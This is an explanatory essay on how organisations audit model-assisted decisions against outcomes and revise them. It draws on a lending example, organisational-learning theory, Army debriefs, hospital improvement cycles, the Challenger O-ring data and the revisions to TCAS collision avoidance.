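# Audit-and-revise cycles for AI-assisted decisions

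## What an audit-and-revise cycle is

An audit-and-revise cycle is a routine in which an organisation compares decisions it made with a model's help against what happened afterwards, then makes changes based on what it finds. The model can be a simple points score or a machine-learning system. The decision might be whether to grant a loan, call a doctor to a bedside or send a caseworker to a family's home. The comparison is called an outcome audit. The organisation may then revise the model, the objective it gave the model, or its decision procedure, which is the set of rules and habits staff follow to turn the model's output into an action.

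US bank supervisors expect something of this kind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, lists "outcomes analysis" as one of the two things model validation now focuses on. The practice is less settled for AI systems in general. In a report on monitoring AI after deployment, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

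### The steps

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a simple structure that most of these systems share. The organisation knows some features of a person, such as income and past debts. A model uses those features to predict an outcome, and a decision rule turns the prediction into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, where the organisation acts on every case that scores above it. The organisation uses a prediction because nobody knows the true outcome at the time of the decision. The label is the recorded version of the outcome, which developers train the model to predict.

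The cycle therefore has to start before the outcome exists. When staff make a decision, they record it along with the prediction and their reason. The reason matters most when someone overrides the model, because people are unlikely to remember it a year later. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) base their approach on how English courts review the decisions of public bodies. Their fuller list of what to record includes the model's inputs and outputs, time stamps, the version of the system, what the screen showed the user, and what followed from the decision. They want the record to show what staff actually did, since daily practice often differs from the written procedure. They also warn against keeping everything, because too many logs can overwhelm reviewers and detailed records about people create privacy risks.

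The organisation then waits for the outcomes. Auditors compare them with the predictions and the decisions and look for the cause of any gap, and someone makes a change in response. Finally, auditors repeat the comparison on decisions made after the change. If the change was to the model, this is a revalidation, a repeated test of a deployed model on new outcome data. This step is easy to leave out, and doing it carelessly can make the revision look more effective than it was. An organisation that revises after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, whatever it changed. Leaving a few branches or wards on the old version for a while gives a fairer comparison.

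In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) piloted an audit procedure on systems from two organisations. Under this procedure, the auditor sets the terms of the next round while reporting on the current one. The trigger for the next round can be a date or an event, such as the use of the system in a new social setting.

### Calibration and AUC

Auditors commonly check whether a score is calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match observed rates. If a model gives each of 500 borrowers a 4% chance of default and 20 of them default, the model is calibrated for that band of scores. If 35 default, the observed rate is 7% and the model is too optimistic.

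AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a random case with the outcome a higher score than a random case without it, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with scores of 12% and 6%, and three repaid, with scores of 8%, 5% and 3%. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the defaulter has the higher score in five (the exception is 6% against 8%), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

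A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Doubling every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83 but ruins any calibration the scores had. A model that gives every applicant the average default rate is perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing between applicants.

Before an audit, someone has to decide which measure counts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. The developer answered that the score was calibrated across groups. Both sides relied on the same data, and according to Cobbe and colleagues, no score can in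 practice satisfy both standards.

### One bad year at an invented lender

A hypothetical lender makes 2,400 loans in a year. Its model predicts each applicant's chance of default within twelve months, and loan officers are supposed to approve anyone who scores below 15%. The lender planned for 120 defaults (5%) but had 168 (7%).

No single default shows that anyone erred, since one in twenty borrowers with a 5% score should default. The total is another matter. If defaults are independent of one another, luck moves a count of this kind by about 11 in a typical year, and the lender is 48 over. (In a recession defaults are not independent, and the auditor should look at what other lenders saw before blaming the model.)

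The lender can't decide what to change from the total number of defaults alone. Suppose the model predicted 120 defaults among the approved borrowers and 168 occurred. The auditor splits the loans by type of borrower and finds that 1,800 employees produced 90 defaults, as predicted, while 600 self-employed borrowers produced 78 against a predicted 30. The model underestimated the risk for the self-employed, so the lender needs a new model, or at least new data on that group. If defaults had instead been 40% above the prediction in every group and every band of scores, the ranking of borrowers would still be sound, and the lender could keep the model and map its scores to higher default rates.

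Now suppose the scores had added up to 168 all along. The model was accurate, but riskier people applied than the lender had planned for, and the rule approved them. Here the auditor needs to know how much the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, the lender breaks even on borrowers with a 10% chance of default. A borrower at 12% brings in 0.88 × $500 = $440 on average and costs 0.12 × $4,500 = $540, so the lender loses $100 on each such loan. It should lower the threshold from 15% to 10%. Retraining the model would not help.

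A wrong label is harder to spot. Suppose the lender had trained the model to predict default within six months because those data were available sooner. The model predicted 60 such defaults and 60 occurred, but another 108 defaults occurred in months seven to twelve. An auditor who checks the predictions only against the six-month label will find no error. The fault appears only when someone compares the label with the outcome the lender cares about.

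The last possibility is that the staff caused the problem. Suppose 2,200 loans followed the rule and produced 110 defaults, the predicted 5%, while officers approved another 200 applicants who had scored above the threshold, and 58 of those (29%) defaulted. The model and the threshold worked as intended, so the lender should look at how officers use overrides. If the recorded reasons show that most of the failed overrides cite a personal acquaintance with the applicant, the lender can require a second signature for overrides of that kind and leave the rest unchanged.

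Real cases will mix these causes, but each diagnosis requires a different part of the record (type of borrower, profit by score, later outcomes, overrides). An organisation that never stored that part cannot make the diagnosis later.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Some of these repairs leave the organisation's goal unchanged, while others involve questioning it. The usual terms for these, single-loop and double-loop learning, come from Chris Argyris, an organisational theorist at Harvard. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) uses the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning the heat on or off is single-loop learning, because the thermostat corrects an error without questioning the setting. If it could also question whether to keep the room at 68, that would be double-loop learning. In an organisation, double-loop learning means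 examining the objectives and policies behind an action as well as the action itself.

At the lender, refitting the model is single-loop learning because the aim is still to predict default within twelve months. Moving the threshold to 10% is also single-loop, as long as the lender takes its $500 and $4,500 figures as given. The same change becomes double-loop if someone asks whether $4,500 is the right cost, given that a default also hurts the borrower. Telling officers to obey the existing override rule is single-loop, while asking whether officers or the model should determine the final decision is double-loop. The switch from a six-month to a twelve-month label is a borderline case, because the lender always wanted to avoid defaults but had to question how it had written down that objective.

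Argyris held that nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, and that information systems, quality control and audits of quality control serve only that kind. The label example supports him in one narrow respect, because an audit that measures a model against its own label cannot show that the label is wrong unless someone brings in a second outcome from outside.

Argyris also offered an explanation of why people fail to do so. He argued that errors are much harder to expose when correcting them means reopening an objective or getting a department into trouble, and that subordinates who expect unfair blame may withhold information or send doctored figures to their superiors. His example is a large newspaper whose top managers competed destructively with one another and asked for a clearer structure and tighter financial reporting to fix this. A year after they got both, some errors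 had disappeared, but the harder ones had become less visible because they were now bound up with the new reporting system. One newspaper that Argyris himself advised is weak evidence for a claim about organisations in general, though he says he and Donald Schön found the same pattern in every organisation they had studied.

He also observes that senior managers need abstract figures they can compare across sites, but such figures leave out the process that produced the result. People close to the work know the process but cannot easily generalise from it. The same applies to outcome audits. Senior managers can see from a default rate of 7% that something went wrong, but they will usually need the case files and the loan officers to find out what.

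### How decisions alter the record

The lender's own decisions helped to produce its data, a defect that a thermometer's reading does not have. Those decisions can affect the data in three ways.

Decisions affect whose data is collected later. If a lender turns down most applicants from one neighbourhood, others there may stop applying, and the next model will have less data about them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Those users stop using the product, the developer then collects speech mostly from native speakers, and the product may get even worse for non-native speakers.

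Decisions also limit which outcomes can be observed. If the lender had 6,000 applicants and approved 2,400, it will never learn which of the other 3,600 would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. In an audit, every bad loan shows up as an error, but no wrongly refused applicant does. A stricter threshold will therefore nearly always look like an improvement, and a lender that revised its threshold on default rates alone could keep tightening it year after year.

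Finally, decisions change outcomes. A lender that sees a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction has then helped to cause the outcome, a case of performative prediction. A prediction can also help to prevent the outcome. If a hospital treats a patient whom a model flagged and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

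Each of these becomes a feedback loop once the altered data go back into the system. Pagan and colleagues sort such loops into five types by the part of the system that the decision affects, and lending offers an example of each.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | Refused groups stop applying | Representation |
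| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Only approved borrowers have a repayment record | Representation |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate leads to default | Measurement |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan alters someone's ability to repay | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repayment raises the credit score | Measurement |

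Representation bias means the data no longer resemble the population. Measurement bias means the recorded quantity is a poorer proxy for some groups than for others. Historical bias means the data accurately describe conditions that earlier unfair decisions created.

Selection of people corresponds to the sampling loop, and hidden outcomes to the ML model loop. Changed outcomes correspond to the outcome loop, which is closely related to the individual and feature loops. Distinguishing the loops is useful because their remedies differ. If repayment data were available for every applicant, whatever the decision, the ML model loop would disappear, but the higher interest rate would still cause defaults. Pagan and colleagues note in a footnote that the ML model loop can distort evaluation data as well as training data, in which case the audit relies on data with the same distortion it is meant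 to detect.

A feedback loop can reduce a bias as well as create one, as two of their simulations show. In the first, 1,000 people use a platform, those who receive no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain. The less interested of two groups falls from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the second, the platform starts by underestimating one group's interest, and the feature loop corrects the error almost completely because each round brings in accurate new information. The parameters are invented, so the simulations don't measure how often either outcome happens in practice. The dangerous kind is the runaway loop, in which an error leads to the collection of data that seems to confirm it, as can happen when police patrols determine where crime gets recorded.

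### Sample size and delay

Even with a clean record, a small audit misleads. Suppose the lender has revised its procedure and wants to know whether the default rate has really moved between 5% and 7%. By the usual standards the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. The number of loans needed in each period is then approximately

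(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and 0.02 is the difference to detect.

With 500 loans in each period, the auditor would expect 25 defaults in one and 35 in the other, and would recognise the difference as real only about one time in four. The other three times, the auditor would report "no significant change", which a busy manager may read as "no change". Smaller differences take far more loans to detect, about 8,200 in each period to tell 5% from 6%. A jump from 5% to 13%, the size of the problem with the self-employed borrowers, takes only about 200 in each period.

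The lender must also wait 23 months after the change for an answer. It makes 200 loans a month, so it needs eleven months to make 2,200 of them, and then another twelve months to see whether the last ones default. By then the economy and the mix of applicants have probably shifted, and the lender may well have revised the model again.

Vadlamani and colleagues treat late and missing labels as normal in deployed systems. They propose that auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, and report the uncertainty, instead of giving a single verdict. This is sensible, but their position paper lays out a programme, and better statistics cannot shorten the wait for a twelve-month outcome. A lender that needs results sooner can instead audit missed payments in the first three months and have its 2,200 results after 14 months. It would then rely on a proxy with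 an even shorter horizon than the six-month label, which missed 108 of its 168 defaults.

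## How organisations learn from outcomes: debriefs, improvement cycles and the Challenger launch

Organisations had routines for comparing their decisions with the results long before they had models to audit. Researchers have studied two of these routines closely: the after-action review, a group discussion the US Army developed for training exercises, and the plan-do-study-act cycle, which hospitals use to test changes in care.

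### The after-action review

Until the 1970s, Army units got their feedback from an umpire. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how an umpire decided whether a mock assault had succeeded by weighing the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire told the soldiers what they had done wrong. Soldiers resented these lectures and often didn't believe them.

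In 1973 the Army introduced exercises that gave it a better record of who had hit whom, so that soldiers could agree on the facts and then discuss the reasons. Each soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. Later exercises used lasers instead. The Army also borrowed from the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who had gathered soldiers straight after combat and interviewed them as a group to reconstruct the battle.

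The US Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the review into four parts. Participants review what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what went right or wrong, and work out how to do the task differently next time. They name the person responsible for each change. A facilitator asks questions, but the participants are meant to find the answers. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion. A squad can hold its review on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members.

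In an example invented by Morrison and Meliza, a tank platoon is destroyed while crossing open ground because another platoon failed to cover it. The company learns in the review that the second platoon reached its position late, and changes how it coordinates covering fire with movement. This is single-loop learning, because the company does not question the commander's intent or the Army's standards.

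Reviews often don't run as designed. For *After Action Reviews*, Salter and Klein (2007) observed forty reviews at an Army training centre and found that many facilitators, even very good ones, talked too much and turned the discussion into a lecture. Some felt they had to get through all their prepared slides. Salter and Klein also cite an earlier study of six taped reviews, in which the leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions. Participation was highest where the leader asked the most questions.

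A good discussion achieves little if nobody acts on it. The US Army's newer training circular, announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), has a chapter on follow-up, including retraining and revised procedures. Training has a large advantage because a unit can repeat the exercise and see whether the change worked.

### How much debriefs help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples from studies that measured performance with and without a debrief. On average, performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief (d = 0.67), where the standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. This is a large effect for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

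The paper describes the effect of debriefs as a 25% improvement, and its percentages match a shift in rank. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 puts the average debriefed performer at about the 75th percentile of people who had no debrief, 25 percentile points above the middle. The 25% figure doesn't mean that debriefed teams made a quarter fewer errors or finished a quarter faster.

The effect is also somewhat smaller than the headline figure. Three samples had very large effects (d between 2.83 and 4.71), and without them the average falls to 0.54. Effects averaged 1.07 in studies with subjective ratings, against 0.58 in those with objective measures. Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report similar results for designs with and without a separate control group, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't replace random assignment.

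A later and larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), combined 61 studies and found a similar benefit (d = 0.79). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only performance while the newer one covers several kinds of training outcome. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, these include attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, which can rise after a debrief even if performance doesn't improve.

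The two analyses differ on what makes a debrief work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a much larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but the lower figure comes from only two samples. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that video and similar aids made almost no difference, while Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of the event consistently helped. Both analyses found that a debrief works better when it reviews the kind of performance it is meant to improve, such as the performance of the team as a whole when the team wants to improve together.

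The main limitation for outcome audits is that most of the evidence comes from simulations or training. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples involved simulated tasks, and QIC-WD likewise notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. A crew in a simulator knows within minutes whether the patient survived and can try the same scenario again, whereas the lender in the previous section had to wait a year for its outcomes. Six samples from real settings gave an encouraging d = 0.56, but the discussions still concerned specific events participants had just been through.

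### Plan-do-study-act in hospitals

The plan-do-study-act cycle (PDSA) is closer to an audit, because it requires a prediction and data. Suppose a ward wants patients to receive antibiotics sooner. Staff plan a change, such as storing the drugs on the ward, and predict that it will cut the usual wait from 90 minutes to 60. They try it with one nurse's patients for a week, then compare the waits with the prediction. Depending on the result, they adopt the change, drop it, or adjust it and test the new version on more patients in the next cycle. *The problem with Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles* (Reed and Card, 2015) notes that this kind of repeated testing is central to several popular management methods, including lean and six sigma.

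Few published projects follow the plan-do-study-act method. *Systematic review of the application of the plan-do-study-act method to improve quality* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) found little small-scale testing, and only 7 of 47 projects used quantitative data at least monthly to guide their cycles. A later review, *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019), reports that just two of the 73 projects in the 2013 review met the method's recommendations.

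Knudsen and colleagues looked at 120 projects to improve hospital care, published in 2015 and 2016, and 118 of them reported an improvement. A 98% success rate is hard to believe. Teams whose projects failed probably wrote fewer papers. Teams also tend to start a project when their figures look bad, and bad figures often improve on their own.

Of the 50 projects that set a quantitative target in advance, 32 reached it, while 68 of the 70 that set no target reported an improvement. The two rates measure different things, because hitting a target is harder than improving by any amount. But a team without a target can also choose its definition of success after seeing the data.

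Seventy-two projects described their cycles well enough for a fuller check. Knudsen and colleagues looked for four features:

| Feature | Projects with it, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Lessons from one cycle informed the next | 57 |
| Regular data, with at least three points in time | 48 |
| A stated reason to expect the change to work | 26 |
| A small test before full introduction | 10 |
| All four | 3 |

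Some teams may have run small tests and left them out of their papers. McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (2019) by studying 421 cycles that 39 healthcare teams in north-west London had recorded as they worked. Only seven cycles met all six of the study's criteria. Of 294 fully documented cycles that involved a test or the collection of information, 36 included an explicit prediction.

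The missing predictions matter most for an audit. If a team never wrote down what it expected, almost any result will seem to confirm the plan.

The London programme did improve. No cycle in its first round of projects contained a prediction, while 17.5% of cycles in the third round did. Between those rounds, the programme started selecting teams that agreed to use the method, spread the training over the life of each project and gave teams more hands-on help. It made these changes together, so nobody can tell which helped. The study measured whether teams followed the method, so it is unclear whether their patients did any better.

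The wider evidence on quality improvement in healthcare is "very mixed", according to *Does quality improvement improve quality*, and many of the better-designed studies had disappointing results. Because so few teams carried out the full cycle, these results are weak evidence of how well the full cycle works, but they show that an organisation can adopt the name and forms of a learning cycle without doing most of the learning.

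### Four ways experience misleads

Even a team that follows every step can draw the wrong conclusion.

In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Levitt and March describe superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions relate to the results. They observe that almost any routine seems to work in very good times, and almost none does in very bad ones. Suppose a lender introduces longer interviews with applicants just as the economy recovers. Defaults fall, and the lender credits the interviews. It could test this by keeping the shorter interview at some branches and comparing their defaults with the rest.

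Denrell and March, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), show that learners who repeat what worked and avoid what failed become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. If 100 hospital wards each try a new procedure once, and it works 60% of the time, about 40 will see it fail. Wards that then drop it for good will never discover that it was better than the old procedure, which works 50% of the time. Wards where it succeeded at first keep using it, so they eventually learn its true success rate. Experience therefore corrects excessive optimism much more reliably than excessive pessimism. Similarly, a lender that refuses a whole group of applicants after a few early defaults never learns how many of the others would have repaid.

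Outcome bias affects how people judge a decision once they know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by giving students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon offers a man with chest pain an operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision to operate as better when the man lived than when he died, although they had the same information about the odds. Even students who said, when asked, that outcomes should not count were influenced by them. An auditor can reduce the problem by having someone judge a sample of decisions from the original file, with the outcomes removed.

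The last difficulty is that the most important events are often too rare for statistics. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations cope with this. An organisation can study a single event in great detail, as aviation accident investigators do, or learn from near-misses and simulated events. But near-misses are ambiguous. If a pilot turns away just in time to avoid another aircraft, one analyst may conclude that a collision nearly happened and another that the safeguards worked. More near-misses will not settle the disagreement unless the organisation has decided beforehand what would count as a warning.

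### The Challenger data

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The forecast was unusually cold, and on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion.

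*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) re-examined the evidence available before the Challenger launch. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Seven of those 23 flights had heat damage to O-rings in the relevant joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The pre-launch discussion concentrated on flights with damage, and it is hard to see a pattern from those alone because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days.

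The other 16 flights, the ones without damage, had all taken place at 66°F or above.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with about one in six of the warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven flights with damage would be 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data. A lender would make the same mistake by examining the incomes of only those borrowers who defaulted.

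Dalal and colleagues then estimated the risk at 31°F, the joint temperature at launch. They used a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a probability to a measured quantity. If *p* is the chance of damage to one of the six main O-rings in these joints and *t* is the temperature in Fahrenheit, their fitted equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*.

At 60°F this gives *p* ≈ 0.14, or a little under one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F it gives *p* ≈ 0.82, or about five of the six. A damaged ring could destroy a shuttle only if the gas also got past a backup ring. After allowing for the later steps, Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting for a day at 60°F would have reduced this minimum to 2%.

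I would treat these numbers with some caution, because no shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of the Challenger's launch temperature. Lavine objected in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991) that nobody could tell from the data which curve was right so far outside their range. I would put more weight on the table than on the 13%, because the table doesn't depend on a curve. The table was also enough to justify a delay, since a delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of a crew.

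It is also unfair to blame the engineers for failing to draw the right chart. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues defended them in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), writing that the engineers did not have the full set of joint temperatures that evening. Roger Boisjoly had been one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch. On this account, the failure came earlier, because NASA and Thiokol had inspected the rings after every recovered flight but nobody had routinely compared all the results, including those from flights where nothing went wrong, with the temperatures.

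The 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight would still survive 24 flights about one time in twenty. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four flights were too few to support the managers' figure. Feynman compared the reliance on past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the next.

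### Normalised deviance

The O-rings had shown damage since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why NASA kept flying with a concept she calls the normalisation of deviance. She argues that people gradually come to treat departures from the standard as normal because each one is small and nothing terrible follows.

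Engineers investigated the early damage, calculated that the rings could tolerate more of it, and classed the risk as acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In 1985 gas burned through a main ring in a different joint and damaged the backup. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

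Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the common view that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. NASA's procedures required quantitative evidence, and the engineers' case that evening looked weak by this standard, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. On her account, following the existing procedures more strictly would not have prevented the launch.

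Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that this explanation attributes to culture what was due to power. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the danger as normal. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months before the launch that the joint could cause a loss of life, and managers overruled him and his colleagues the evening before it. Vaughan's account explains the years of small decisions before 1986 better than it explains that evening, when people with more authority rejected a warning from people with less.

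Engineers often learn that a standard was stricter than necessary, and relaxing it can be the right response. A justified relaxation and a dangerous one may look much the same at the time, but outcome bias makes the difference seem obvious afterwards. Vaughan's theory gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck its wing. The accident board found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage. But Challenger and Columbia were both disasters, so they can't show how often accepted deviations end badly. Researchers would also need to count the deviations that turned out to be harmless, just as NASA needed to consider the 16 flights without O-ring damage.

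## Aircraft collision avoidance: revising a cockpit advisory system after accidents

Airliners rarely collide, so the people who maintain collision-warning systems have few events to learn from. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a cockpit computer that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. After a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Germany in 2002, the authorities changed the pilots' procedure, the system's logic and the wording of one instruction. The new procedure came within 17 months of the collision, but European rules gave airlines until December 2015 to finish installing the new software.

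### How TCAS II works

TCAS sends a radio signal about once a second, and nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The system works out their distance from the delay in the reply. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the system then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest and compares it with set thresholds. For example, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

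The first alert, "traffic, traffic", prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Its calculations assume that the pilot will respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

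A controller usually learns about an advisory only when a pilot reports it by radio. The controller's screen also warns of conflicts, normally well before the cockpit advisory, but FlightGlobal notes that the two alerts sometimes come almost together. The controller and TCAS can then give a crew opposite instructions within seconds.

### The near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller cleared a climbing Boeing 747 through the path of a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the controller noticed the conflict and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, the cockpit collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued advisories for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

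The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and believed the controller had taken it into account, so he descended. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and descended too. At the last moment the DC-10 pulled up and the 747 dived beneath it, with an estimated 130 feet between them. The sudden movement injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived. Investigators calculated that the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet at closest approach if its crew had followed TCAS.

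According to the bulletin, both aircraft had TCAS version 6.04a, which could not reverse its advisories in this situation. A reversal would have changed the DC-10's advisory to a climb once it was clear that the 747 was descending. Version 7.0, which Europe was then introducing, allowed reversals between two TCAS-equipped aircraft for this purpose.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS version 7.0. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict too late to keep them safely apart. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar and TCAS data in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

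| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller starts an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports a TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

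In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command to descend, so both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Version 7.0 never reversed its advisories because it could not do so while two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, as these two were throughout their descent, Chabert and Drévillon (2008) explain in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*. The logic also assumed that each crew would obey its own advisory. The Tupolev's unit therefore still treated "climb" as a good solution, since climbing would have prevented the collision, even though the crew was descending. Chabert (2004) concludes in *SIR Final Report* that TCAS met its specification but the reversal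 logic failed to achieve its purpose.

German law limits the BFU to preventing future accidents and leaves blame and liability to others. This helped widen the inquiry beyond the Tupolev crew's decision. The BFU also faulted the Swiss air traffic control company for tolerating single-controller night shifts for years, and found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

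### What was known before Überlingen

EUROCONTROL's analysts had found the reversal problem more than two years before the collision. *EMOTION-7 Final Report* (Arino, 2003) describes simulations from early 2000 in which one pilot manoeuvred against an advisory. Reversals often came too late or not at all. In one set of encounters, limited to cases where one pilot disobeyed and TCAS issued a reversal, near-collisions were 2.2 times as common with TCAS as without it. Because the set was limited to those cases, we can infer little from the figure about the overall benefit of TCAS.

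The analysts proposed a software change in October 2000 and spent much of the next two years trying to show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the scenario was realistic and that their change would help. The FAA agreed in June 2001 to try to reproduce the findings, and eventually confirmed them. Arino lists five real cases of the scenario between January 2001 and March 2002. Four were in Europe, and the fifth was the near-collision over Japan, which is a doubtful example if both aircraft had the older version.

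There were also technical reasons for caution. The first fix could help in only about half of the relevant cases because only one of the two TCAS units was allowed to start a reversal. In the worst set of encounters, near-collisions were still 1.3 times as common with the fix as without TCAS. Tests on US traffic patterns showed another problem.

Even immediate approval would probably not have put new software in both aircraft by July 2002. A clearer rule for pilots was a faster option. In June 2001, The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described the conflict between the controller and TCAS. Fullbrook, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that Japanese investigators planned to urge the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to tell pilots to follow TCAS. But the Überlingen collision came only 17 months after the near-collision.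 ICAO took about that long to change the rule after Überlingen, so a prompt start in 2001 might only just have been in time.

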